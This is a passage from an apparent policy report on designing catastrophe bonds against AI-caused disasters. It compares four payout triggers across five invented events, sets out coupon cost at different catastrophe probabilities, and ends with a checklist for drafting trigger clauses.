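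| Parametric | 2 million customers lose power for 48 hours, or the developer's main model is offline for five days | The developer |
| Index | Insured AI losses from one event reach $2 billion | A fund for victims, whichever developer was responsible |
| Escrow-then-court | Either parametric measurement locks the money, and a liability ruling or reviewed settlement releases it | Victims, through the escrow agent |

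The five events are also invented, and each happens in the bond's second year or begins then.

1. Criminals direct an AI agent to attack power companies. Three million customers lose power for four days, and insurers eventually pay $2.5 billion. The developer would owe $1.5 billion if a court found it liable.
2. A software fault takes the developer's main model offline for a week. Insurers pay businesses $600 million, and nobody is hurt.
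3. The government orders the same model off the market for 30 days because it suspects a danger. No harm occurs.
4. Over four years, 3,000 people claim that the developer's chatbot injured them. Their claims average $400,000, or $1.2 billion in total.
5. AI agents cut power and communications across several states for two months. Courts there stay closed for a year and a half, but banks reopen within weeks.

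| Event | Court judgment | Parametric | Index | Escrow-then-court | Likeliest dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | Pays in 2–7 years if victims settle or win | Pays within weeks | Pays in 6–24 months | Locks within weeks, pays in 2–7 years if victims settle or win | Whether the criminals' act clears the developer, and which insured losses count |
| Week-long outage | Doesn't pay | Pays within weeks | Doesn't pay | Locks, then returns the money | Whether a slow or partial service is "offline" |
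| Ordered withdrawal | Doesn't pay | Pays within weeks | Doesn't pay | Locks, then returns the money | Whether "offline" includes a deliberate shutdown |
| Chatbot injuries | Pays after 5 years or more, but only if the claims count as one event | Doesn't pay | Probably doesn't pay | Never locks | Whether 3,000 injuries with one cause are one event |
| Closed courts | Pays years after courts reopen, if at all | Pays within weeks if the data survive | Pays once insurers can count claims, perhaps in 2–3 years | Locks, then waits for the courts | Whether backup data or a substitute decision-maker is valid |

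The parametric bond is the only one that pays quickly after either blackout, but it also pays by mistake for the outage and the withdrawal because it measures the model's downtime. Removing that measurement would prevent both mistakes, but the bond would then cover only blackouts. Adding the expert panel's finding on cause would also prevent them, and the bond could still pay while the courts were closed, as long as the panel could meet.

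Paying for the outage is a mistake only because the developer bought protection against catastrophes. The same payout would be correct for an insurer whose customers rely on the model.

The escrow design avoids both false payouts but locks $500 million each time, though the panel's 90-day review would limit how long the money is locked. The closed courts are a more serious problem, because the money reaches escrow within weeks and then stays there until a ruling that no court can issue. For the escrow to work in the worst disasters, the panel must be able to release the money if courts stay closed beyond, say, six months.

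If the fifth disaster were a pathogen instead of a blackout, neither measurement would detect it, so the parametric bond would pay nothing and the escrow bond would never lock. The index might include the claims if its agency surveyed life and health insurers, but the existing cyber indexes wouldn't include them.

None of the four triggers fits the chatbot injuries, although claims of this kind already exist. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed features to create psychological dependency. Also in 2025, a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to EconoFact. Five verdicts of that size, or fewer than 3,000 claims of the average size in the example, would exceed the court trigger's $1 billion threshold. But they would come from separate accidents, and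 the bond would not count punitive damages.

Ordinary liability insurance suits the chatbot claims better than an aggregate bond, which adds up losses over a period instead of counting one event. Chubb's late 2025 bond, the first aggregate cyber bond in the standard format, adds up losses over a year. The chatbot claims average only $300 million a year, so a bond with an annual threshold of $1 billion would not pay for them. Thousands of similar claims would also give liability insurers the loss record that they lack for catastrophes.

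### What changes with the probability

The best trigger also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. The next table uses the error rates from earlier sections and a coupon of six times expected loss. It assumes that the court bond pays after 80% of catastrophes and never by mistake, and that the index bond has one sponsor but pays after a catastrophe at any of five equally risky developers. Each figure is the coupon the sponsor pays for every dollar it can expect to receive after a catastrophe caused by its own model.

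| Yearly chance of a catastrophe at each developer | Court judgment | Parametric | Index | Escrow-then-court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6.00 | $23.10 | $29.70 | $6.40 |
| 2% | $6.00 | $10.20 | $28.80 | $6.10 |
| 5% | $6.00 | $7.60 | $27.10 | $6.00 |

False alarms happen about equally often whether catastrophes are rare or common, so they matter much more when catastrophes are rare. A parametric bond's sponsor then pays mostly for false alarms. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below about 0.4%, the parametric bond is even worse value for its sponsor than the index bond.

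The table treats a dollar paid in five years as equal to a dollar paid next month, but someone who needs a hospital bed or a place to live needs the money soon. If the later dollar is worth half as much, the court and escrow figures double to about $12, and the parametric bond becomes better value than either once the yearly chance of a catastrophe passes about 1.4%. Reti and Weil's estimate of 2% is just above that point, so a modest error in it could reverse the choice. A less accurate measurement would also reverse it, because with false alarms in 10% of years instead of 1%, the parametric bond would be better value only if the yearly chance were above 12.5%.

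The index bond is poor value for a single sponsor at all three probabilities, because most payouts follow another developer's catastrophe. At a 5% chance, its coupon would be about $680 million a year for $500 million of cover. Multiples usually fall as expected loss rises, but not by enough to make this bond worth buying. The bond is better value for victims, because every payout follows a real catastrophe and arrives years before most court awards. At any of these probabilities, it costs $6 per dollar paid to victims, whichever developer caused the catastrophe. A public body buying cover for victims might therefore prefer the index bond, if it could find another way to preserve each developer's incentive to be safe.

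The escrow bond pays out least often, so it has the lowest total coupon at every probability in the table, and a sponsor that compared only total coupons would choose it. At 2%, it costs about $34 million a year, compared with $48 million for the court bond and $71 million for the parametric bond.

### A checklist for a draft trigger clause

Someone reading a draft can test it with the following questions.

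1. Which words link the AI to the harm, and would they cover an attack in which a human willingly helped?
2. What counts as one event, and over what period do losses add up?
3. Who decides whether the event qualifies, by what date, and who takes over if they don't decide?
4. Where do the data come from, could the sponsor change them, and do later corrections count?
5. If the clause requires a court ruling, does it also accept a reviewed settlement or a claim in bankruptcy?
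6. Can the bond still pay if the courts, the data source or the loss-counting agency stops working?
7. Who receives the money, and does that change if the developer goes bankrupt?
8. What locks the collateral, when must it go back to investors, and who pays them while they wait?
9. Can the developer bring about a payout by switching off a model, settling generously or losing a small lawsuit?
10. What would the clause have done during the government-ordered model withdrawal of June 2026, and in each of the five events above?
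11. What yearly chance of a payout did the seller assume, and would the bond still be worth buying if the true figure were half or double that?
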